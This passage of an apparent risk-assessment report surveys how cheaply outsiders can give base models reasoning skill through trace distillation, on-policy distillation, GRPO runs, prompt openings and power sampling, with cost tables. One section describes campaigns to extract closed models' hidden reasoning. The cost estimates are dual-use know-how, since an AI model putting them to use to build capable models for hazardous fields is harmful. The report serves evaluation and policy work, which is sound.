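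### A stronger model need not teach better

In Guha and colleagues' measurements, R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 9 points on a programming benchmark, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's answers scored higher on average than those trained on R1's. When the training questions were about programming, the QwQ-taught student averaged 44.2 and the R1-taught student 42.3. With mathematics questions, the averages were 44.2 and 41.6.

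Weaker teachers are not always better. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model with 14 billion parameters, was a very poor teacher. Its students averaged about 30, and the one it taught programming scored 0.5 percent on the programming tests. QwQ was not the best teacher in every case either, since the student that learned programming from R1 did slightly better in science.

One possible explanation is that Alibaba made both QwQ and the student. QwQ's traces may therefore use phrasing and steps that the student is already fairly likely to produce, which would leave it less to learn besides the reasoning itself. If so, the ranking could change with a Llama student. Whatever the cause, an evaluator cannot judge a model's value as a teacher from its benchmark scores. An outsider can also get a good student without access to the best model in the world, since QwQ has 32 billion parameters and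 is free to download.

### From 17,000 examples to 1.2 million

For the final set, OpenThoughts3, the team had QwQ answer about 75,000 questions 16 times each. This gave 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The science questions came from physics forums and organic chemistry textbooks. The team fine-tuned OpenThinker3-7B on these examples. The first version of the paper *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compares this model with the project's earlier models of the same size, beginning with the 7-billion-parameter version of Bespoke-Stratos.

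| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

For a model this small, training on 17,000 traces barely improved AIME scores, while training on a million improved them greatly. The number of examples cannot account for all of the improvement, because OpenThoughts3 is only a fifth larger than its predecessor but raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points. Most of that gain probably came from the better recipe and the change of teacher.

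Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the traces of s1.1 and LIMO, the small hand-picked sets. Both gave lower scores than OpenThoughts3 on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. OpenThinker3-7B outscored LIMO's own 32-billion-parameter model by 12 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 13 on GPQA. Evidently, a large set of traces can make up for a small model in mathematics, but much less in science, where the larger model has more stored knowledge.

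OpenThinker3-7B also beat DeepSeek's student of the same size, by an average of 12.4 points over 12 tests. Its 20.5-point lead on GPQA is somewhat doubtful, because Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 percent for DeepSeek's student, while DeepSeek had measured 49.1. With DeepSeek's figure, the lead would be under 5 points. The lead in mathematics is more reliable, because the two teams' AIME 2024 scores for DeepSeek's student differ by only about 4 points. OpenThinker3-7B also scored well ahead on HMMT (42.7 against 25.0), a university-run contest that Guha and colleagues had kept aside until the end.

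The training did not improve results on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, another held-out test, made up of very hard questions by specialists in many fields. The model scored 12.7 percent before this training, and OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2 percent. These questions often require specialist knowledge that 1.2 million traces about other subjects could not supply.

The training also did not teach the model to work as an agent. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a successor project, tested models on tasks that require using tools over many steps, such as fixing bugs in real software. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 0.6 percent and DeepSeek's student 0.5 percent, while a model of similar size trained for command-line work averaged 26 percent. The low scores probably reflect a lack of practice with tools more than a lack of intelligence. But they show that an outsider would have to add more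 than general reasoning before a small model could carry out a long task on its own.

### What it would cost, and who could pay

Neither team reports what it cost to train a student, but DeepSeek's cost can be estimated from the s1 run, which cost about $20.50. DeepSeek's examples contain about 920 times as many tokens as s1's. DeepSeek made two or three passes over its examples, compared with five for s1, so training a student the size of s1's model would take 370 to 550 times as much computation. At the same efficiency and hourly price, that would cost about $7,500 to $11,300.

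Training OpenThinker3-7B costs around $4,000, assuming that the traces average 6,000 tokens, about the length of DeepSeek's mathematics traces, and that training makes three passes over them. Longer traces would raise the cost proportionally. Generating the examples is also affordable. Guo and colleagues estimate that writing DeepSeek's set took 5,000 hours of processor time, or $10,000.

The search for the recipe cost the most. On the same assumptions, each of the 1,000 experiments would cost about $100 for training and up to $400 for new traces.

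| What an outsider does | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Downloads a finished student | nothing |
| Trains a 7-billion-parameter model on the public OpenThoughts3 set | $4,000 |
| Trains a 32-billion-parameter model on a set the size of DeepSeek's | $7,500–11,300 |
| Has an open-weight teacher write a new set of that size | $10,000 |
| Repeats the OpenThoughts experiments | up to $500,000 |

These prices cover only processor time and assume that everything works the first time. A determined hobbyist could afford the 7-billion-parameter run, and a small company or university group could afford a new set of traces and a larger student. For the rest, including the search for a good recipe, the OpenThoughts team used public supercomputers in Germany, Italy and Texas and had support from the Toyota Research Institute. Nobody has to pay for that search again, because the team has published both the recipe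 and the data.

An evaluator assessing what an outsider could do with a base model should therefore consider a budget of $10,000 to $20,000 as well as one of $20. The difference in results is very large for models of around 7 billion parameters and smaller for larger models. Even so, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 16 points more than s1.1 on AIME 2024.

### Where the traces come from

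This kind of distillation depends on a supply of written reasoning. Guha and colleagues date the practice to the release of models such as Gemini, QwQ and R1, which let users see long reasoning traces. Developers of closed models have since become more protective. They typically show only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, and many forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

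OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped an organized attempt, under way since July, to obtain the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI calls this adversarial distillation, defined as the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Such campaigns can be very large. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million exchanges, more than ten times the number of examples in OpenThoughts3.

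In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gave the company's reasons for treating such distillation as a safety issue, and in particular for protecting exact reasoning traces that could teach computer-security skills. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes an experiment that supports this argument. OpenAI trained student models for coding and defensive security work, giving some of them exact reasoning traces and others high-level summaries. The students with exact traces did better after supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of RL.

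OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, so independent evidence is useful. Hwang and colleagues condensed traces for mathematics and science, and their results support the same conclusion. OpenAI's experiment extends the finding to a field with obvious potential for misuse. Defensive security differs from attack, but both start with finding a weakness in a program.

OpenAI seems to have made extraction much harder. O'Shei reports that in an internal test, the success rate of one kind of attempt fell from 54 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. He also objects to the policy, arguing that paying customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

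A modest outsider can ignore nearly all of this. R1 and QwQ are open-weight models that write out their reasoning in full, and the OpenThoughts sets of 114,000, one million and 1.2 million examples are public, so somebody who wants to give a base model general reasoning skill needs nothing from a closed model. They may not lose much by doing without one. The s1.1 model, taught by R1, did better than the original s1, taught by Google's closed Gemini model, and the OpenThoughts experiments suggest that a still stronger teacher might not improve a small student.

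Protecting closed models against distillation can make a difference in fields where those models are well ahead and public traces are scarce. An outsider who wants expert reasoning about computer intrusion or laboratory work would have to use an open-weight teacher, and the student would inherit that teacher's mistakes. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a student's capabilities also depend partly on how many outputs its trainers can obtain and how much computation they can afford. A person with $10,000 is short of both if the outputs have to come from a protected model.

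Protection may also slow the open-weight teachers, if their developers learn from closed models. How much they do is disputed. Wildeford recalls that in January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that they did not deliberately include OpenAI outputs in their base model's training data, but that the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. If so, some of the copying is unintentional, and hiding the reasoning does not stop developers from collecting answers that users have already posted.

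How much danger a new base model adds also depends on which open-weight teachers are available. Anyone who can use R1 to write traces can also ask R1 a harmful question directly, and R1 outscored all six of its students on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. A distilled student is cheaper to run, and the smaller ones fit on a home computer, but it is not more capable than its teacher. Evaluators should worry more about a base model with more knowledge of biology than any open-weight reasoning model has. Training it on a teacher's traces would add the habit of reasoning to that knowledge, and the result could be better at a dangerous task than any model already free to download. None of DeepSeek's students tests that case, because all of them had less knowledge than R1.

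## Thinking Machines and others: small runs that start from the student's own attempts

The students of R1 and QwQ learned by reproducing text that a teacher had written. In two other methods, RL and on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own attempts. ("On-policy" means that the student writes the training text.) RL scores each attempt by its final answer, while in on-policy distillation a teacher model scores every token. Both methods usually follow a supervised fine-tune, and the prices advertised for the cheapest runs exclude that step.

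### Reinforcement learning with a group of answers

Many small RL runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and a program gives each answer a score $r$, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

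The result $A_i$, called the advantage, is the number of standard deviations by which answer $i$ scores above the group's average. Some older methods need a second neural network to estimate how well the model should do on each question. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

In its simplest form, the update then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log p(t_{i,j}\mid x, t_{i,1},\dots,t_{i,j-1}),$$

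where $x$ is the question and $t_{i,1},\dots,t_{i,n_i}$ are the tokens of answer $i$. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. The full version also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the problem of the school with 834 music pupils, and answers 1,251, 1,002, 556 and 2,502. Only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training also makes a sound first step in a wrong attempt less probable.

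If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all four attempts about 66 percent of the time. RL therefore needs problems the model can already solve sometimes, and a program that can check its answers.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation does without the marking program. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it and reports how probable it would have found each token at that point. If $c$ stands for the question and everything the student has written so far, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, the loss at each position is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

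$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_S}\left[\log p_S(t\mid c)-\log p_T(t\mid c)\right]$$

The average is over tokens that the student would write. Ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's tokens instead, which is why this version is called "reverse". The loss is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. In practice, each token gets a reward of $\log p_T - \log p_S$. If the student gave its token a probability of 50 percent, the reward is about −2.3 when the teacher would have given it 5 percent, and about +0.6 when the teacher would have given it 90 percent.

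Training rewards the student for writing what the teacher would probably have written in the same position, whether or not the final answer is right. In Lu's example, a small Qwen model is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treats the question as arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the misguided passages. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it. Lu compares this to a chess coach who grades each of the player's own moves.

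The method doesn't require checking the answers, so it could also work in fields where no program can mark them, if the teacher is reliable there. It also requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write, which can be obtained from any open-weight model.

Like RL, the method only lets the student learn from tokens it sometimes writes, so a base model that never reasons at length produces little for the teacher to reward. This is why Lu began with a supervised fine-tune.

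### From 60 to 70 percent on a Qwen3 base model

In October 2025, Lu reported an experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, an Alibaba base model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 prompts with traces from QwQ brought its score on AIME 2024 to 60 percent. Lu then compared three ways to reach 70 percent.

The first route was to continue the fine-tune. Scores had been rising with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and Lu extrapolated that the model would need about 2 million. For the second route, RL, Lu used a result from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had reached 67.6 percent from a similar starting point after 17,920 processor-hours. Lu ran only the third route, on-policy distillation, which reached 70 percent in about 150 steps, using some 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each.

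| Step | AIME 2024 (%) | Student's computation | Teacher's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting fine-tune, 400,000 prompts | 60 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Continued fine-tune, to 2 million prompts | about 70, extrapolated | 15 | 34 |
| RL (Alibaba's figure) | 68 | not calculated | none |
| On-policy distillation | 70 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The table gives computation in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and each row covers only what that step adds. On-policy distillation needed 1.66 units in total. Continuing the fine-tune would take about 9 times as much if the teacher's traces already exist, and about 30 times as much if somebody has to generate them. Lu's headline saving of 9 to 30 times comes from these ratios.

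Both ratios leave out the starting fine-tune, which took more than twice as much of the student's computation as the distillation that followed. Including it reduces the saving to about 3.4 times if the computation for generating the traces is not counted, and 4.4 times if it is. The comparison also omits the computation used to train the base model and the teacher, and any used in failed trials. Lu gives no operation count for RL, but judges that it takes about as much computation as the 2-million-prompt route.

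The starting fine-tune would cost about $1,700 and the on-policy stage about $750 at the s1 run's efficiency and hourly price. The on-policy estimate may be low, because processors tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training on it.

The choice of teacher matters even more for judging hazard. Lu calculated the cost as if the teacher were Qwen3-32B, but used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's finished reasoning model, built on the same base model as the student. The experiment therefore gave the base model skills that anyone could already get by downloading Qwen3-8B. An outsider whose new base model has no finished reasoning version would have to use a less closely related teacher, and Lu's experiment does not show how well that works.

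Alibaba's results, which Lu reproduces, compare RL with on-policy distillation more directly. Starting from a model that scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 55.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, RL reached 67.6 and 61.3 percent, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 and 63.3 percent. Distillation took 1,800 processor-hours, a tenth of what RL took. At the $2.96 an hour that NovaSky paid, distillation would cost roughly $5,300 and RL $53,000. As with supervised distillation, mathematics improved more than science, with on-policy distillation removing 43 percent of the errors on AIME and 17 percent of those on GPQA.

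### What a teacher makes cheap

Lu also tested how much of RL's computation goes into searching for a good strategy. After 70 steps of RL on mathematics problems, Lu used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. In another test, training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem was enough for the student to roughly match the teacher on AIME 2024. Someone with a suitable teacher may therefore need very few training problems. This was an easy case, however, because the two models differed only by one short RL run.

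In another experiment, Qwen3-8B could at first answer only 18 percent of questions about Thinking Machines' internal documents. Fine-tuning on a mixture of those documents and ordinary chat raised this to 36 percent, but lowered the model's score for following instructions from 85 to 79. Lu then used the original Qwen3-8B as an on-policy teacher, which brought the instruction score back to 83 and raised the document score to 41. An outsider could try the same method to restore lost skills after training a model on literature from a hazardous field, though answering questions about company documents is much easier than doing laboratory work.

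*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) further reduced the compute needed for the on-policy stage. Normally the teacher has to run throughout training, because the student's attempts change as it learns. Wu and colleagues noticed that the attempts change only a little, so they had the fine-tuned student write them all in advance, had the teacher score them once, and trained on the stored scores. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 63.7 percent on AIME 2024 after its starting fine-tune. Their method raised this to 69.9 percent in 30 processor-hours, while the usual method reached 68.5 percent in 120.

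Thirty hours would cost about $90 at NovaSky's price. But the 30 hours exclude the starting fine-tune, which gave the base model most of its reasoning skill, so the $90 covers only the last six points. Wu and colleagues also found that the same teacher should both write the starting traces and score the attempts. With QwQ's traces and Qwen3-32B's scores, the usual method reached only 65.0 percent. Lu had also mixed QwQ's traces with a Qwen3 teacher, so using one teacher for both might have worked better.

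Tang, writing for NovaSky, shows that an existing RL program needs only small changes to train a student this way. A teacher replaces the reference model, which normally keeps the student from drifting, and the reward becomes the reverse divergence.

Companies also sell this kind of training as a service, so customers do not have to manage processors. Thinking Machines ran its experiments on Tinker, its own training service, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the method is cheap. Together AI, a competitor, describes a recent example in *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*. Qwen3.8-27B answered in Thai when users asked for Lao. By Together AI's own measurement, distillation raised its Lao translation score to 93 percent of the teacher's without damaging its Thai. This is a language skill rather than long reasoning, but it shows that customers can buy distillation for subjects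 far from mathematics.

### TinyZero and Tina

The cheapest RL runs need no teacher during training. In *TinyZero* (January 2025), Pan, Zhang and colleagues applied RL to small Qwen2.5 models. Their published example uses a 3-billion-parameter instruct model and two graphics processors. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 9 can make 24 (3 × 5 + 9).

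The price was under $30, which led to headlines such as The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*. Pan claimed only that the team had reproduced R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model trained by RL alone, "in the CountDown game". The resulting model is good at one arithmetic puzzle. Countdown suits RL unusually well because a program can instantly check any answer and generate as many new puzzles as needed. Success at it is very weak evidence of how the model would do on AIME, let alone in a laboratory.

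Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) achieved more with less money in *Tina*. They used a GRPO-style method with LoRA to reduce costs, and had the model attempt each problem four times. The best model was trained on about half of a set of 7,000 mathematics problems, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 23.3 to 43.3 percent. Training it cost $8 and testing it cost $1. All the experiments together cost $526.

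The starting model was the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters. It had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so the $9 paid for improving a model that could already reason. The tests were also mostly in mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 31.8 percent for the starting model to 36.4 percent for the best trained model, a gain of nine questions out of 198.

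### How weak baselines exaggerate gains

Tina's 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is only six more right answers, based on one run before training and one after. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how much such scores vary by chance. Over ten runs of Tina's starting model, they measured an average of 28.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The Tina team's single run of that model had scored more than five points below this average.

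Open-RS3, an RL-trained version of the same starting model, is another example of how misleading a high score can be. The Tina team measured its score on AIME 2024 at 43.3 percent, the same as the best Tina model's. Hochlehnert and colleagues got an average of 29.7 percent over ten runs, barely above the starting model. Different settings may explain part of the gap, since Hochlehnert's team also found that changing only the hardware could move a score by up to 8 points.

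Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test Tina, but their measurement of its starting model can replace the Tina team's. On the five mathematics and quantitative-reasoning tests that both groups ran, the best Tina model averages 53.4 percent. This is 10.4 points above the Tina team's figure for the starting model but only 5.9 above Hochlehnert and colleagues' steadier figure. The Tina team also used test scores to choose the best version saved during training, which tends to favor lucky runs. Training probably produced some real gain, because all five of the team's main models averaged well above the starting model, but the gain was likely much smaller than 20 points.

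Hochlehnert and colleagues retested RL-trained versions of this starting model and found that only DeepScaleR improved significantly on a range of tests. It scored 37.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 30.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with the starting model's 22.3 percent on AIME 2025. Its pass@10 on AIME 2024 rose by only 0.2 points, which fits the view that RL mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach.

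RL did produce significant gains when it started from true base models, but the choice of baseline matters here too. SimpleRL-Zoo, an RL run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, raised AIME 2024 from 3.3 to 14.0 percent and MATH-500 from 64.6 to 77.9 percent. Alibaba's ordinary instruct version of that model scores 12.3 and 77.1, so the RL run achieved little more than instruction training. Open Reasoner Zero, another run on the same base model, did clearly better, with 19.7 and 83.9. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces gave more dependable improvements, which carried over better to the newer AIME 2025.

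A $9 run probably adds less than its announcement suggests. But a base model's low score can also be a poor baseline for an evaluator, because some ordinary instruction training may raise it a lot before anyone adds long reasoning.

### A reasoning model trained on its own successes

A simpler way for a model to learn from its own attempts is to fine-tune it on the good ones. In November 2026, Nguyen and Trinh tried this in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* with Qwen3.8-27B, which was already a reasoning model. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The solver has to work offline on four modest graphics processors and finish all the hidden puzzles within twelve hours.

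The model made two attempts at each of 1,076 training inputs and solved 959 of them. Nguyen and Trinh kept only traces that reached the known answer, and removed those that looped, ran out of tokens or ended in a guess. Adding some earlier successes on public test puzzles brought the total to 1,036 traces. Fine-tuning on them with LoRA took about seven hours on one processor. The score on hidden puzzles eventually rose from 26.81 to 44.03.

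Most of that rise came from changes in how they ran the model. They gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a short program to check its answer against the example grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had measured a score of 42.36 for the untrained model with no time limit, so the whole effort only brought the model to about the score it could already reach with enough time.

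The effect of the training alone is hard to distinguish from chance. With one attempt per input and the same limit on thinking, the untrained model solved 57 of 172 public inputs and the trained model solved 63. Some of those puzzles were also in the training data. An earlier attempt to train the model on answers without reasoning produced a model that scored only 2.08 on the hidden puzzles.

Other forms of self-training can do harm. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model as its own teacher, giving the teaching copy extra information such as the solution. Across five Qwen3 and Olmo models, this lowered accuracy on contest mathematics by up to 17 percent of its previous value, possibly because a teacher given the answer doesn't need the searching and checking that the student still has to do.

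How an evaluator runs a model that can already reason may matter more than another cheap round of training. Before any fine-tuning, Nguyen and Trinh got 9.86 on the hidden puzzles with Qwen3.8-27B at its low reasoning setting, and 26.81 at its highest setting with a generous limit on thinking. They also had to fix a fault that made the model end its reply mid-reasoning. The fix raised accuracy from 37 to 67 percent on a small set of puzzles the model was known to be able to solve.

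## Olmo 3 and Qwen3: how much reasoning is already in the base model

How an evaluator runs a model can matter just as much before the reasoning stage. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues took base models with no further training, wrote the first two tokens of every reply, and let the model write the rest. Olmo-3-7B, the smaller Olmo 3 base model, rose from 42 to 78 percent on MATH-500 when its replies began with a full stop and blank line (a single token) followed by "Okay". Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 72 to 87 percent when its replies began with "Alright" and a comma.

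The table compares these results with RL-trained versions of the same base models. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | with opening | after RL | Qwen3-14B | with opening | after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 87 | 87 |
| AIME 2024 | 12 | 23 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| AIME 2025 | 12 | 23 | 30 | 8 | 21 | 22 |
| HumanEval | 50 | 70 | 69 | 86 | 83 | 89 |

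On MATH-500, the two tokens raise scores as much as RL does. On AIME 2024, they raise Olmo's score only about half as much as RL does. Qwen's opening matches RL on AIME too, but that was an easier comparison. The Allen Institute trained the RL version of Olmo, whereas Wang and colleagues trained the RL version of Qwen, in 300 steps with replies of at most 4,096 tokens.

Both RL models went straight from the base model to RL without learning from a teacher's traces, so neither had a full reasoning stage. On ordinary competition problems, the opening recovers most of the skill missing relative to Olmo Think, which had the full stage. It recovers much less on hard problems.

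### Choosing an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues found their openings without looking at any correct answers. They first listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to write itself, averaged over 30 training problems. They then had the model continue each opening 16 times on each problem, and measured how much the 16 final answers agreed. If $\hat p_c(a\mid x)$ is the share of replies to problem $x$ that begin with opening $c$ and end in answer $a$, the measure is the entropy

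$$H_c(x)=-\sum_a \hat p_c(a\mid x)\log_2 \hat p_c(a\mid x).$$

This measure is 0 when all 16 replies agree and 1 when they split evenly between two answers. The chosen opening is the one with the lowest average. For Olmo, that average was 0.44, compared with 1.46 when the model wrote its own opening.

The method relies on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones. To check this, the team scored 500 openings on MATH-500 against the answer key. The chosen opening ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best.

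The search requires generating 9,600 replies. If they average 5,000 tokens and each token takes about two operations per parameter, the search takes about $7\times10^{17}$ operations, a seventh of the computation in the s1 run. It should cost well under $20.

### Longer replies, or better ones?

The opening also made Olmo's replies longer, 6,700 tokens on average instead of 4,800, so the gain might have come from the extra length alone. To test this, Wang and colleagues cut all replies off at the same length and graded what was left. Replies with the opening scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, and they reached the RL model's accuracy with about half the tokens. Some other openings produced replies twice as long but scored worse than no opening. Pairs of random tokens did not help either.

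RL seems to teach Olmo to do much the same thing. It raised the probability that the model begins with the chosen opening from 14 to 65 percent. The base model scored 78 percent on MATH-500 when it continued openings written by the RL model, while the RL model scored only 44 percent when it had to continue the base model's openings. So most of RL's benefit on these problems came from changing how the model starts.

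That does not hold for harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. RL raised its score from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 percent, about a third of that gain. They then let the base model write, but substituted the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, raised the score to 18.4 percent.

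Most of the gain therefore came from choices later in the reply, which are hard to imitate. Three-quarters of the substitutions in the successful replies examined were ordinary changes of wording, and inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5 percent.

### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

"Okay" opens 83 percent of the reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. To test whether this is why the word works, Wang and colleagues took the model from before mid-training and ran a shortened mid-training, of 10 billion tokens, on three versions of the text. The first was unaltered. In the second, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The table gives MATH-500 scores in percent.

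| Mid-training text | No fixed opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| The same, with "Question:" replaced by "Okay," | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

When asked to factor $ab+5b+2a+10$ in a reply beginning with "Chicken", the model trained on unaltered text made up a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and factored it correctly. After the last edit, when the reply began with "Okay", the model wrote an unrelated question and answered it. A full-length run on 100 billion tokens showed the same pattern with higher scores. With "Chicken" as the opening, the model trained on edited text scored 77 percent, compared with 18 percent for the one trained on unaltered text.

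The experiment shows that a word triggers reasoning because of the text that surrounded it in training. It does not show that the reasoning ability came from those traces, since the team only changed a word in them and never removed them. "Okay" had already improved accuracy before mid-training began, and it still worked after the team removed it from the mid-training text. Ordinary pretraining must have supplied some of the association, and perhaps some of the skill.

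Even so, Olmo's mid-training includes a lot of reasoning data. Ettinger and colleagues list nine sources, including traces from QwQ and Gemini and 1.25 billion tokens from the OpenThoughts2 set. They added this data to prepare the model for later training. The nine sources together contain nearly twice as many tokens as the set DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. A model released as "base" can therefore have already had much of its reasoning training, without the last step that makes it reason by default.

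An evaluator of a 2026 base model should assume that it may have been trained on reasoning traces, even if the developer has not published its data. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's data, but the large effect of "Alright," suggests that the model was trained on many traces that begin that way.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B, an older model released in 2024. With the prompt they used for Olmo, 94 percent of its replies contained no recognizable answer, and the opening with the best agreement was the end-of-text marker. With worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 19 percent on MATH-500, and every opening they tried lowered that score.

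### Sampling more carefully

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also left the parameters alone, and they let the model choose its own opening. They changed how it picks among the replies it could write. If $p(y)$ is the probability of a whole reply $y$, their method, power sampling, aims to draw replies in proportion to

$$p(y)^{4},$$

so that probable replies become far more common and improbable ones almost vanish.

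A low temperature, the usual way to make a model favour likely outputs, sharpens the choice of each token separately. Power sampling instead sharpens the probabilities of whole continuations. Suppose one first word leads to a single continuation with a probability of 40 percent, and another leads to three continuations with 20 percent each. With an exponent of 4, a low temperature weighs $0.4^4$ against $0.6^4$ and picks the first word only 16 percent of the time. Power sampling weighs $0.4^4$ against $3\times0.2^4$ and picks it 84 percent of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a step that leads to one likely line of reasoning over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

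Nobody can list all possible replies, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts the new version $y'$ in place of the old one $y$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^4\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^4\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$

where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. After ten such attempts the model adds another block. The whole procedure writes about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary reply.

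On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent that the same model reached after RL. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0 percent, more than three-quarters of the improvement, and anyone can change that setting for free. A base model's score at its default temperature may therefore reflect mostly sampling noise.

The method also does little for hard problems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, compared with 84.4 percent after RL. On AIME 2024, the model scored 9.6 percent with the method, slightly below its score with ordinary sampling. Long replies seem to be part of the problem, since the share of AIME replies with no final answer nearly doubled.

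### When the base model overtakes the trained one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with RL-trained versions, giving each model hundreds of tries at each problem. The RL-trained models did better at pass@1, but as the number of tries grew, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

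Zhang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-4B on AIME show how the gap closes.

| Tries per problem | Base model (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find solutions more often without giving it new ones. As evidence, they show that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's replies, and that it could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems the RL model solved.

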